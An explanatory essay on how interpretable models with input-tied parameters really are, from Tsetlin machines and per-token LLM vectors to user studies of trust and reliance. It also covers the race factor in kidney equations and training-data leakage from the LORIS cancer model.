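A determined doctor could read 160 clauses in an afternoon, but Halenka and colleagues write that large datasets typically produce hundreds or thousands, too many to inspect by hand. In the settings that Thambawita and colleagues take from published examples, the machine for a dataset of 569 breast tumours has 800 clauses for each of the two outcomes, or nearly three clauses per patient. The machine for film reviews has 20,000 clauses and 10,000 literals, so training adjusts 200 million counters. Although each counter corresponds to the presence or absence of one word or short phrase, nobody could learn how the model works by reading them.

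Developers choose the number of clauses, and these examples don't show that a much shorter list would have been less accurate. The software can also limit the number of literals per clause, which makes each rule easier to read but doesn't shorten the list.

For large models, researchers summarise the clauses instead. Shende, Granmo and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*, trained a machine with 25,000 clauses to recognise features of faces, such as a smile. Its F1 score was 86.6%, against 88.1% for a standard neural network. They point out that a clause can't explain a prediction on its own, so they overlay all the matching clauses to make a picture. Halenka and colleagues rank the inputs by importance, using methods that include SHAP and LIME, which researchers developed for black boxes.

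A summary of this kind is a post-hoc explanation, and people choose Tsetlin machines to avoid those. The Tsetlin machine still has one advantage over a neural network, which is that software can print every clause that matched a given patient, in terms of named inputs, and anyone can count the votes. The model is still decomposable in Lipton's sense, but it has so many parts that a reader learns little from any one of them.

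### One matrix for each character

Hospital records are also sequences, and an antibiotic given after an infection means something different from one given before it. An early test of whether a sequence model could keep its parameters tied to its inputs used text. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, built a network that predicts the next character from the previous ones. Like other recurrent networks, it reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running summary, a vector h called the hidden state. Unlike them, it has a separate matrix W and bias vector b for every character. Reading the character x changes the hidden state to

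new h = Wₓ · old h + bₓ

A last linear step turns h into a score for each possible next character. Because the network has no ReLU or other non-linear step before these scores, anyone can multiply out the formula. After three characters, the hidden state is

h₃ = b₃ + W₃b₂ + W₃W₂b₁ + W₃W₂W₁h₀

where h₀ is a learned starting state. Each of the first three terms starts with the bias of one character and passes through the matrices of the characters that follow it. The scores therefore split exactly into one contribution per earlier character, plus a constant and the effect of the starting state.

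The researchers use this to explain how the network completes "annual revenue". After "annual reve", the next letter could be "n", for "revenue", or "r", for "reverse". The contributions from "reve" alone make "r" more likely, but adding those from "annual" makes "n" more likely. The contributions from "reve" don't depend on the text before it, so they would be the same without "annual". In an ordinary recurrent network they could change, so the effect of "annual" couldn't be isolated exactly in this way.

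An exact split can still mislead when an input acts through its matrix. Suppose a version for medical records has a hidden state that is a single number starting at zero. An infection adds 2 to it, and an antibiotic multiplies it by 0.25 and adds nothing. An infection followed by an antibiotic gives a total of 0.5. The formula assigns all of this to the infection and zero to the antibiotic, although removing the antibiotic from the record would raise the total to 2. The contributions add up correctly, but a doctor would have to delete an entry and run the model again to find out what difference it made.

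This dependence between symbols also makes the network accurate. The table gives the error on Wikipedia text in bits per character (lower is better). The GRU and the LSTM are recurrent networks with gates that control what information they keep.

| Parameters | Simple recurrent network | GRU | LSTM | Input-switched network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 1.88 | 1.83 | 1.85 | 1.92 |
| 320,000 | 1.69 | 1.66 | 1.68 | 1.71 |
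| 1.28 million | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.58 |

When Foerster and colleagues made all the characters share one matrix, the error rose to 3.1 bits. Each character's contribution then depended only on which character it was and how far back it appeared, much as in a logistic regression with a coefficient for each character in each position. The error was half that when later characters could transform the contributions of earlier ones.

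The design worked less well with more symbols. A network that used pairs of characters as symbols, of which there are 729, had an error of 3.55 bits per pair, against 3.4 for an LSTM of the same size. Every symbol needs its own matrix, so a network with 729 symbols and 1.3 million parameters has room for only about 40 hidden coordinates, compared with 216 in the single-character network. On a larger collection of text, the best version had an error of 1.36 bits per character, and an LSTM of similar size had 1.1. A vocabulary of 5,000 diagnosis codes with 216 hidden coordinates would require about 234 million parameters, many of them for codes that few patients have.

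Each character in the Wikipedia model has its own 46,872 numbers, none of which has a meaning by itself. The letter q's matrix combines 216 unnamed coordinates, which can be rotated as freely as those of an embedding table. A rotation leaves every character's contribution the same but can change every number in q's matrix.

Foerster and colleagues used this freedom to look for coordinates that a person can understand. In a toy task, a network with 35 hidden coordinates had to track how deeply two types of brackets were nested, up to five levels. After a change of coordinates, the matrix for an opening square bracket raised the count of square brackets by one and left the other count unchanged. They fully worked out how the network did this task, but for the Wikipedia model they found only broad patterns, such as vowels having similar biases.

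### One vector for each token

The idea of giving each symbol its own parameters has returned in large language models. These models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *STEM* (Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives every token its own vector in several layers of the network, in addition to the usual embedding at the start.

In an ordinary layer of this type, one step takes the vector x for the current position, which already contains information from the preceding text, and computes

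y = D(SiLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

G, U and D are matrices that all tokens share, SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first factor is a gate that controls how much of each entry of Ux passes through. STEM replaces Ux with a vector u that it looks up for the current token:

y = D(SiLU(Gx) ⊙ u)

A token's vector is the same in every sentence, but the gate that multiplies it depends on the context. Suppose the vector is (2, −1). If the gate is (0.1, 0.9) in one sentence and (0.9, 0.1) in another, the products are (0.2, −0.9) and (1.8, −0.1), so the entry with the larger magnitude changes from the second to the first.

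Sadhukhan and colleagues compared several versions of a model with about 350 million parameters on eight tests of common sense and general knowledge:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 49.7% |
| Token vectors in a third of layers | 50.9% |
| Token vectors in half of layers | 54.2% |
| Token vectors in all layers but the first | 53.4% |
| Token vectors in a third of layers, replacing the gate | 49.1% |

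In the last version, the gate no longer depended on the context, and accuracy fell below the ordinary model's. Parameters tied to one token helped only while another part of the layer could respond to the context. At a larger scale, STEM scored 56.6% and the ordinary model 55.8%. To achieve this gain, STEM had to store 6.75 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion, although it used slightly fewer parameters for each token than the ordinary model.

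Other developers have taken similar approaches further. *JTok* (2026) reports that token-specific parameters improve models with up to 17 billion other parameters, and Google's Gemma 4 models have a vector for every token in every layer.

*STEM* shows that replacing one word's vectors with another's can change a model's answer even when the text stays the same. After "The capital of Spain is", the model's most likely next word is "Madrid". When the researchers replaced Spain's vectors with Germany's in every layer that has them, the most likely word became "Berlin", and the probabilities of the leading candidates closely resembled those for a question about Germany. In longer examples, a prompt about the United States produced a description of Prague with the Czech Republic's vectors, and of Sacramento with California's.

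So the token vectors hold much of what the model uses to answer such questions. But the researchers give only examples of the exchanges, with no success rate over a large set of facts, so their claim of high reliability with few side effects needs more evidence. Exchanging the vectors also has much the same result as typing "Germany" instead of "Spain", so it doesn't show which numbers hold the capital, the language or the currency.

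### Knowing where a parameter acts and knowing what it means

A logistic regression's coefficient for diabetes takes effect only for patients with diabetes, and it adds 0.7 to their log-odds, so we know both when it applies and what it does. We also know when Spain's vectors apply, and we can find them without training a sparse autoencoder or running any other analysis, but we don't know what the numbers in them mean.

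The signs and sizes of the vector entries are partly arbitrary. Reversing the sign of the tenth entry in every token's vector and of the tenth column of D leaves all predictions unchanged, as does multiplying those entries by 100 and dividing the column by 100. The entry-by-entry gate prevents free rotation, so the axes are more fixed than in an ordinary embedding table, but they still have no labels.

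Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Compression of Per-Layer Embeddings via Cross-Layer Latent Vector Quantization*, analysed a Gemma 4 model with 11 million of these vectors, which make up 35% of its parameters. When they replaced each vector with the average for its layer, the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 92.9% to 43.5%. So the differences between tokens matter, but they don't reduce to a few properties that a person might name. Each vector has 256 entries, and describing 90% of the variation between tokens in a layer took between 212 and 227 directions. The layer's later steps ignore some of this variation, but even after accounting for that, the typical number was 158.

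*User as Engram* (Li, 2026) separates the two kinds of knowledge by writing new facts into a language model. In this type of model, called Engram, each short phrase, rather than each single token, determines which rows of a memory table the model reads, usually about 16. Li changed those rows to store a personal fact, such as the name of someone's cardiologist. In a test sentence, the calculation changed at the position that read the rows and stayed exactly the same everywhere else. Teaching the model the same fact with a common fine-tuning method changed the calculation at every position.

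Li therefore knew exactly where the edit would act. But software calculated the new numbers from the desired answer, either in a single calculation or by adjusting them step by step, so Li didn't choose them by knowing what they meant. The same edit failed in the wrong layer, so the numbers' effect depends on the shared network around them.

Even the location can be the wrong one for a fact. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, point out that this memory follows phrases, not facts. Suppose someone wants to change the employer of a person called Alex. "The employer of Alex" looks up "of Alex", while "Where does Alex work?" looks up "does Alex", so an edit to the first set of rows may not affect the second question. They measured this on a standard set of test edits:

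| Method | Edited question | Same question reworded | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| Simple edit to the subject's rows | 99.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% |
| EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

EngramEdit does better because it generates several wordings of each fact, searches for a change that produces the new answer for all of them, and divides that change among the rows involved. It makes smaller changes to rows for common phrases, which many unrelated sentences also use. This method edits the model reliably without requiring anyone to interpret it.

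A hospital could train a similar model on sequences of diagnosis codes and give asthma its own vectors. A doctor could then find those vectors immediately and count how many patients had contributed to them. The count would be useful for rare diseases, since *Beyond N-gram* (2026) warns that training rarely updates most entries in large tables of this kind. But the doctor couldn't tell from the values in the vectors that asthma lowers the model's predicted risk. To find out, the doctor would have to run the model with and without the asthma code, as with any black box.

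## Whether people understand and decide better with visible parameters

A visible formula only helps someone who reads it correctly and acts on what they read. Researchers have tested whether people do this, but their experiments measure four different outcomes:

- **Simulation:** a person can predict what the model will output for a given case.
- **Error detection:** a person notices when the model is badly wrong and corrects for it.
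- **Trust:** a person believes the model or chooses to use it.
- **Decision quality:** a person makes better final decisions with the model's help.

Understanding, trust and appropriate reliance can each improve without the others. A nurse who can add up a point score in her head may still follow it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, classes trust as a subjective measure. It lists over-reliance (following bad advice) and under-reliance (rejecting good advice) separately from trust because researchers can measure them from people's behavior.

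### Two coefficients or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, describe four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. The simpler version of the model used two inputs:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version added six inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a model with either two or eight inputs and either visible or hidden coefficients, and the fifth had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so the four groups with a model differed mainly in how the model looked.

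After ten practice apartments, participants with a model saw twelve more. For each one, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The effect sizes in the table are calculated from the reported test statistics. By convention, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small and one of 0.8 is large.

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Two visible coefficients gave the best guesses, by about 0.9 standard deviations; eight visible coefficients gave the worst |
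| Following the model on ordinary apartments | No significant difference between two visible coefficients and the eight-input black box |
| Detecting a large error | People who saw coefficients corrected the model less, by about 0.2 standard deviations |
| Decision quality on ordinary apartments | No meaningful difference between the four groups with a model |

The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and predicted a price of about $1.5 million. People who saw the model's coefficients stayed closer to that inflated price than people who didn't, although they might have been expected to object to the amount added for each bathroom.

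Visible coefficients had little effect on trust either. People who saw two coefficients were 0.25 points more confident in the model, on a five-point scale, than those with the eight-input black box, but they didn't follow it more closely. The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high. The difference in confidence wasn't significant this time, but the other main results held.

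Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment. Guessing the model's output first may also have anchored them to a high number. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they knew there would be a model, and visible coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the fourth, 800 people skipped the guessing step, and half saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw coefficients again corrected the model less, by about 0.35 standard deviations. With the warning, people corrected the model more, and seeing coefficients made no significant difference.

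These results suggest some easy changes to a clinical system. It could have doctors enter their own estimate first, flag unusual patients, and hide the coefficients until someone requests them. The researchers propose all three changes but did not test them in medicine.

The poor results with eight coefficients also fit *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), in which 1,000 people tried to work out the outputs of models usually considered interpretable and to predict how an output would change if an input changed. Their accuracy fell as the models required more arithmetic operations. Both tasks measure simulation, so they don't show whether people would have made better decisions with the shorter models.

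### Log-odds and the probability scale

The apartment model's coefficients were in dollars, which are easy to understand. A logistic regression's coefficients are in log-odds, so the same coefficient changes some people's risk more than others'. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a coefficient of 1.61 multiplies the odds by five. That raises Alice's risk from 10% to 36% and Bob's from 25% to 63%. If "high risk" starts at 50%, the change puts Bob in the high-risk group but not Alice, and neither could easily tell that from the coefficient.

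Their remedy is the Linearised Additive Model (LAM), which converts a trained logistic model without retraining it. Normally, an S-shaped curve turns the log-odds total, s, into a probability. A LAM replaces the curve with a straight line:

risk = 0.5 + s/(2α), with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1

The constant α is about 2.6, which minimizes the squared error between the line and the curve. Dividing each coefficient by about 5.2 therefore converts it to percentage points. The coefficient of 1.61 becomes 31 points, which raises Alice to 41% and Bob to 56%.

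Applying this to the invented model of diabetes and age reveals a problem for medicine:

| Patient | Logistic regression | LAM |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.7% | 0% |
| Diabetes only | 9.1% | 5.8% |
| 75 or over only | 13.0% | 13.5% |
| Both | 23.1% | 26.9% |

Diabetes now adds its full coefficient of 13.5 points for an older patient, but only 5.8 for a younger one, because the younger patient's total starts below zero. A LAM turns every risk below about 7% into 0% and every risk above about 93% into 100%. In the heart-attack survey described earlier, where 5.68% of people had had an attack, it would probably give most people a risk of 0%. Dervovic and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a larger α, which would turn fewer risks into 0% or 100% but follow the curve less closely.

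On public credit and bankruptcy data, converting three types of logistic model to LAMs lowered the AUC by between 0 and 0.003. It also slightly worsened calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual rates. The average calibration error rose by roughly 0.005 and the largest by roughly 0.03. On data from the lending company Lending Club, however, two of the converted models gave about 80% of applicants a risk of exactly 0 or 1.

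For the user study, the researchers invited 101 AI researchers and practitioners at the bank JPMorgan and analysed answers from 36. Each scenario showed the coefficients of a two-input logistic regression and of its LAM, along with one case and both models' outputs for it. Participants then had to say whether each output would rise or fall when one input changed, and by roughly how much.

The LAM's success rate was between 3 and 16 percentage points higher than the logistic regression's on the direction of the change (a 95% confidence interval), and between 23 and 50 points higher on its size. The most common answer about size with the logistic regression was "don't know". Yet most participants said neither model was easier to use. Of the others, 13 chose the LAM and one chose the logistic regression.

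The study measured simulation under conditions that favoured the LAM. Nobody told the participants what kind of models they were looking at, so they had to infer the formula from a few examples, and a straight line is easier to guess than an S-shaped curve. A hospital can explain its formula and print a table that converts points into risks, as the makers of clinical point scores do. The table makes the sum easy to use without rounding small risks to zero. Still, the participants worked with such models professionally, so their difficulty is a reason not to assume that a doctor can judge the size of an effect from a raw coefficient.

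### Whether people choose a transparent model

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) measured trust by whether people chose to use a model, and decision quality by the accuracy of their answers. In the study, 280 members of the public predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time, with a bonus for accuracy. The model was a GAM with six inputs and an average error of about 80 bikes. Half of the participants saw its curves before they started, and the others saw none.

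One group could change the model's predictions freely. The rest had to decide at the start whether to use the model for all 20 predictions, and 63.9% of those who had seen the curves chose to use it, compared with 60.2% of those who had not. With so few people, this result is compatible with anything from a decrease of about 11 points to an increase of about 18, so it doesn't rule out a useful effect.

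Letting people adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes made a clearer difference, raising the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%. People may therefore care more about being able to adjust a model's predictions than about seeing how it works.

Participants who saw the curves had an average error of 108.8 bikes, against 115.9 for the others, but this difference was not significant either. The researchers estimate they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect this small. They showed the curves only once, before participants knew they would have to choose, and did not check whether anyone had studied the curves.

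### Doctors reading the curves of a GAM

Members of the public may have little reason to study curves about bicycles. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) gave twelve doctors at a German university hospital a GAM that predicted deaths in intensive care. The model had 34 curves for single inputs and 34 terms for pairs of inputs. The doctors watched a ten-minute video and then examined eight of these terms, four of which a team of experts had judged to contradict medical knowledge.

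The doctors read individual values correctly 91% of the time. They were right 83% of the time on yes/no questions about the terms, such as whether a breathing rate of 35 carried a lower risk than one of 30. Guessing would have given 50%, so 83% is roughly what people would score if they knew two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest. The doctors' median rating of their own understanding was "certain". The researchers warn that doctors may overestimate how well they understand these graphs.

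Pair terms caused no more wrong answers than single curves did, which is encouraging for models with interactions. The doctors' comments pointed to other difficulties, especially curves that jumped up and down and bands too narrow to see.

The doctors also had to decide which terms to keep in the model, and they hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.01. It would have been 1 if every doctor had rejected the four suspicious terms and kept the others. Hegselmann and colleagues think some doctors kept most terms and planned to treat the model's output with caution, while others kept only the terms that matched their medical knowledge.

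The study measured how well doctors read the model's terms, which is one part of simulating the model, and had them practice reviewing the model. It did not measure whether they treated patients better, and it had no comparison group that used a black-box model.

### Clinicians' opinions of explanations

Many clinicians say they prefer transparent systems. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study by Gombolay and colleagues in which clinicians compared several ways of explaining advice on neurological disorders and found decision trees the most explainable. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of people marking brief awakenings in sleep recordings, participants rated the usefulness of transparent support 9.0 out of 10 and black-box support 7.4. More of them also said the transparent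 version had influenced their decisions (75% against 62.5%), though such influence helps only when the advice is right.

Other studies tested post-hoc explanations. *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026) assessed whether 30 clinicians, half of them nurses, could understand the contributions that SHAP assigned to each input, and concluded that the values made the tool easier to interpret. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* found that an explanation in clinical terms raised clinicians' trust and acceptance more than SHAP values or the result alone. This finding is also relevant to white-box models, because a GAM's list of contributions looks much like a list of SHAP values. The GAM's list is exact, but a doctor may still want it explained in clinical language.

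More trust can also be harmful. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation leads people to trust wrong advice. According to *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* with primary care doctors and laypeople found that explanations might do more harm than good in some situations. The participants looked at images of skin, so the result may not apply to coefficients on named inputs.

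In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician described opening an explanation only when the AI's estimate differed from their own. This saves time, and it would catch some errors, since a doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous would probably question a low risk estimate for an asthmatic patient with pneumonia. But a doctor with this habit won't open the explanation when they make the same mistake as the model.

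### Reading at the bedside and auditing in advance

Defenders of input-tied parameters can object that the largest experiments used unrepresentative participants and tasks. Someone paid $2.50 to estimate apartment prices online has little at stake and only a few minutes' practice, while a doctor may use the same score for years. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept that experts or medical tasks might give different results. They also note that their eight-input model had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, because this was correlated with the number of bedrooms. Participants may have taken the negative coefficient for a mistake, much as a doctor might misread the negative age term in the blood-pressure example.

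Practice seems to help. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who saw the two-input model began to make first estimates close to its predictions before seeing those predictions. They had apparently learned what a bathroom and a square foot were worth. This could be an advantage for staff who use a score every day, although they would also learn the model's errors.

Defenders of transparent models mainly reply that the benefit comes from checking the model before anyone uses it. Hegselmann and colleagues point out that clinicians often have no time to verify an explanation for each patient, but they can review a transparent model's terms once and then use its predictions. Caruana and colleagues make a similar case for models that people can validate and edit, and their best example is the asthma term.

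The apartment experiments provide some unexpected support for this reply. The researchers looked for cases in which the model would fail by reading its coefficients, which showed that it overvalued extra bathrooms, and then choosing apartments with too many of them. They write that this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the same coefficient did not help participants notice an error, but they were estimating a price, whereas the researchers were looking for faults and could choose which apartments to examine.

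But a successful audit by a model's own developers is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. The study of German doctors came closest to testing auditing, and the doctors' disagreement suggests that the final model would depend heavily on who reviewed it. Hegselmann and colleagues recommend that a team from several disciplines repeat the review whenever the hospital retrains the model, perhaps every month. A team might settle some disagreements, but the study had each doctor decide alone. A better test would plant known errors in a model, give some reviewers its terms and others a black box with the usual testing tools, and count the errors each group found and the correct terms it removed by mistake.

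## What visible parameters have revealed in medical use

Planting errors in models would test auditing under controlled conditions, but a case from medicine already suggests how well visible parameters work outside experiments. For more than twenty years, the equations that US laboratories used to estimate kidney function included a published factor for Black patients. A cancer model on a US government website has since shown a drawback of visibility, because people can tell from its parameters which group of patients it was trained on.

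### A factor for race in the kidney equations

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which is how much fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring it directly is slow and expensive, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. The 2009 version of the CKD-EPI equation, which became a US standard, is

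eGFR = 141 × min(c/κ, 1)^α × max(c/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

Here c is creatinine in mg/dL, and κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. The exponent α matters only when creatinine is below κ. The developers fitted a linear regression to the logarithm of measured GFR, so the factor of 1.159 corresponds to a coefficient of 0.148 on the log scale.

For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6, the equation gives a GFR of 141 × 4^−1.209 × 0.9929^55 = 17.8. If his record lists him as Black, the laboratory multiplies this by 1.159 and reports 20.7. In the US, patients become eligible for transplant evaluation when their GFR falls below 20, so a white man with this blood test result would qualify, but a Black man would not.

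Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023), in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, trace the factor to the 1999 MDRD equation. Its developers found that Black participants had more creatinine in their blood than white participants with the same measured GFR, age and sex, so they added a factor, about 1.21 in the widely used version. Muscle produces creatinine, and the developers cited studies reporting that Black people have more muscle on average. Mohottige and colleagues consider those studies badly flawed. They also note that staff had assigned participants' race by skin colour, and that the analysis counted 87 Hispanic and 17 Asian participants as white.

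In the data behind the 2009 factor, Black participants' measured GFR was on average 15.9% higher than that of other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. The factor described this difference but didn't explain it. According to *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, including measures of body composition did not eliminate the errors caused by leaving race out, so muscle is at best part of the reason. The equations also performed poorly in several African countries and overestimated kidney function in two groups of people with African ancestry in Europe. Doctors had treated the factor as a fact about Black people's bodies, when it depended on who took part in the studies, most of which were American.

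### More than twenty years in plain sight

Before 2021, laboratory reports typically listed two GFR values, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, as a kidney specialist explains in HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). A doctor could see the effect of the race term by comparing the two values, without looking at the formula.

In July 2020, after campaigns by clinicians and community groups, two US kidney organisations formed a task force to reconsider the race factor. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that the task force worked for ten months and recommended that every US laboratory immediately adopt a new equation without race. This equation, 2021 CKD-EPI, has the same form as the old one with slightly different numbers, and it gives the 55-year-old man a GFR of 19.1 whatever his race. The US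 transplant system has prohibited race-based estimates since July 27, 2022, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*.

The term lasted so long partly because it came with a plausible explanation. The 1999 equation also seemed to be an advance for Black patients, because its developers had included them in the study, while its main predecessor was based on 249 Canadian men of unrecorded race. Kidney doctors had far more expertise and time than the people in the apartment experiments, but they had little reason to investigate a visible number that already had an accepted explanation.

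Beyond the statistical mistake, critics objected that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for biology, and that an average difference between groups is weak evidence about an individual. They could see from the formula how much race changed an estimate, but not whether race should be included. Still, as with the asthma effect, race's influence would have been much harder to find and measure in a neural network.

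### Accuracy after the change

The developers of the 2021 equation compared several versions with direct measurements in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black. The table gives the median error in mL/min per 1.73 m² of body surface:

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race factor | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the factor deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
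| 2021, creatinine only | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

Deleting the race factor from the kidney equation was as easy as deleting the centred asthma term from the pneumonia model. But because "not Black" was the reference category, deletion gave Black patients the estimate used for everyone else, rather than an average. Refitting the equation without race instead divided the error between the two groups.

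Williams (2023) argues in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* that the original equation led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and other patients with the same measured GFR. The table supports part of this argument, since the two groups' errors differ by about 3 with the race factor and by more than 7 in the 2021 creatinine equation. Adding cystatin C, another substance that the kidneys filter, to the creatinine equation reduces the difference to about 3 without a race term. A better measurement could therefore supply most of the missing information, but nobody could have learned this from reading the coefficient.

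The change also moved people across the threshold for a diagnosis. The developers projected that the share of Black adults with chronic kidney disease would rise from 14.3% to 16.3%, while the share of other adults with the disease would fall from 11.7% to 10.3%, a drop of about 3 million people. Williams gives a higher projection of 5.51 million non-Black adults losing the diagnosis. Earlier diagnosis can lead to earlier treatment, but a GFR estimate that is too low can also keep patients from drugs they could safely take.

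European laboratories had the same visible term but made a different choice. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, reports that their federation still supports the 2009 equation without the term for Black patients. This version keeps the estimates accurate for most Europeans, but it has the largest error for Black participants of any version in the table.

### Time on the transplant list

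Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, followed 1,616 Black adults with kidney disease whose estimated GFR was at least 20. The estimate later fell below 20 for 462 of them when calculated with the race factor, and for 589 when calculated without it. Removing the factor shortened the median time to reach that threshold from 13.9 years to 12.0.

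They also had direct GFR measurements for some patients. Among those with a measured GFR of 20 to 25, estimates averaged 5.1 too high with the factor and 1.3 too high without it. Selecting patients by a low measurement makes estimates look somewhat too high, so this comparison favours the version without the factor. But it still suggests that deleting the factor did less harm near the transplant threshold than in the developers' test, where Black participants had much healthier kidneys, and that a single multiplier may not have suited both groups.

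The most accurate equation may not be the fairest for patients on the kidney waiting list. UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds* describes research suggesting that the creatinine equation without race may reduce racial differences in waiting time more than the equation that adds cystatin C.

In January 2023, the transplant system began requiring hospitals to find Black patients whom the old equations had delayed and to credit them with the lost time. This was feasible because the factor was published, so anyone with an old laboratory report could divide the estimate by 1.159 or 1.21. HCPLive reports that 21,119 candidates received credit, with a median of 1.7 years. After the policy took effect, the transplant rate for Black candidates rose immediately by 5.3 per 1,000 listings and then slowly declined. The rate for other candidates did not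 change significantly. The study compared rates before and after the policy, so something else may have contributed to the increase.

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). Some may not have qualified, because doctors discovered their disease only when their kidneys failed. Others lacked the paperwork, and even a transparent formula can be rerun years later only if someone has kept the inputs. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 274 patients at one hospital were eligible, but 104 had no copy of the necessary laboratory results.

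### The birth calculator

A US calculator from 2007 estimated a woman's chance of a vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean. It was a logistic regression that subtracted about 0.67 from the log-odds for Black women and 0.68 for Hispanic women. For a 30-year-old with a body mass index of 25, no previous vaginal birth, and an earlier caesarean for a reason unlikely to recur, it gave a 75% chance, or 60% if she was Black. In 2021 its developers published a version without race or ethnicity, which predicted about as well.

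The kidney factor adjusted an estimate that researchers could check against a direct measurement, whereas the birth calculator predicted an outcome that doctors partly decide by choosing when to stop a labour and operate. If Black women received different care, the race term could have reflected that care rather than a difference in their bodies, much as the asthma term reflected intensive care. A low score could also discourage a woman from attempting a vaginal birth, and then there would be no outcome to test the prediction against.

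Because the terms were visible, critics in both cases could point to a specific one and easily calculate its effect on a patient. But the birth terms remained in use for 14 years and the kidney factor for 22, so visibility alone was not enough, and someone with the standing and motivation also had to object. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that more medical specialties have since moved away from race-based tools.

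### What LORIS reveals about its training data

LORIS is a logistic regression that predicts whether a cancer patient will respond to immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. It has six inputs: the number of mutations in the tumour, previous drug treatment, the blood protein albumin, the ratio of two types of white blood cell, age and cancer type. Because cancer type is one-hot coded, the model has 21 coefficients and an intercept. Its developers found that it outperformed the other models they tried, including neural networks. Anyone can use it on a US government website.

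Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026), in *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models*, tested whether they could identify which groups of patients were in the training data of LORIS, a model with visible parameters. They considered six groups with public data, each with 35 to 964 patients. LORIS's released parameters identified the correct group, the one with 964 patients, with near certainty. Coefficients estimated from the outputs of the LORIS website also pointed most strongly to that group, although a related group from the same original dataset scored highly too.

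The researchers then trained many similar models on different combinations of the groups. The table shows how often they could correctly tell whether a group had been included, depending on what they could see of the model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Yes/no predictions | Predicted probabilities | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained once | 82% | 91% | 93% |
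| Logistic regression, averaged | 91% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| Small neural network | 74% | 86% | 63% |

The neural network's parameters revealed less than its predictions did, probably because it is harder to extract information from 818 entangled numbers than from 22 separate ones. The separate parameters that make a logistic regression easy for a doctor to read also make it easy to compare with other models. But hiding the parameters would not have prevented disclosure, since the predicted probabilities revealed almost as much.

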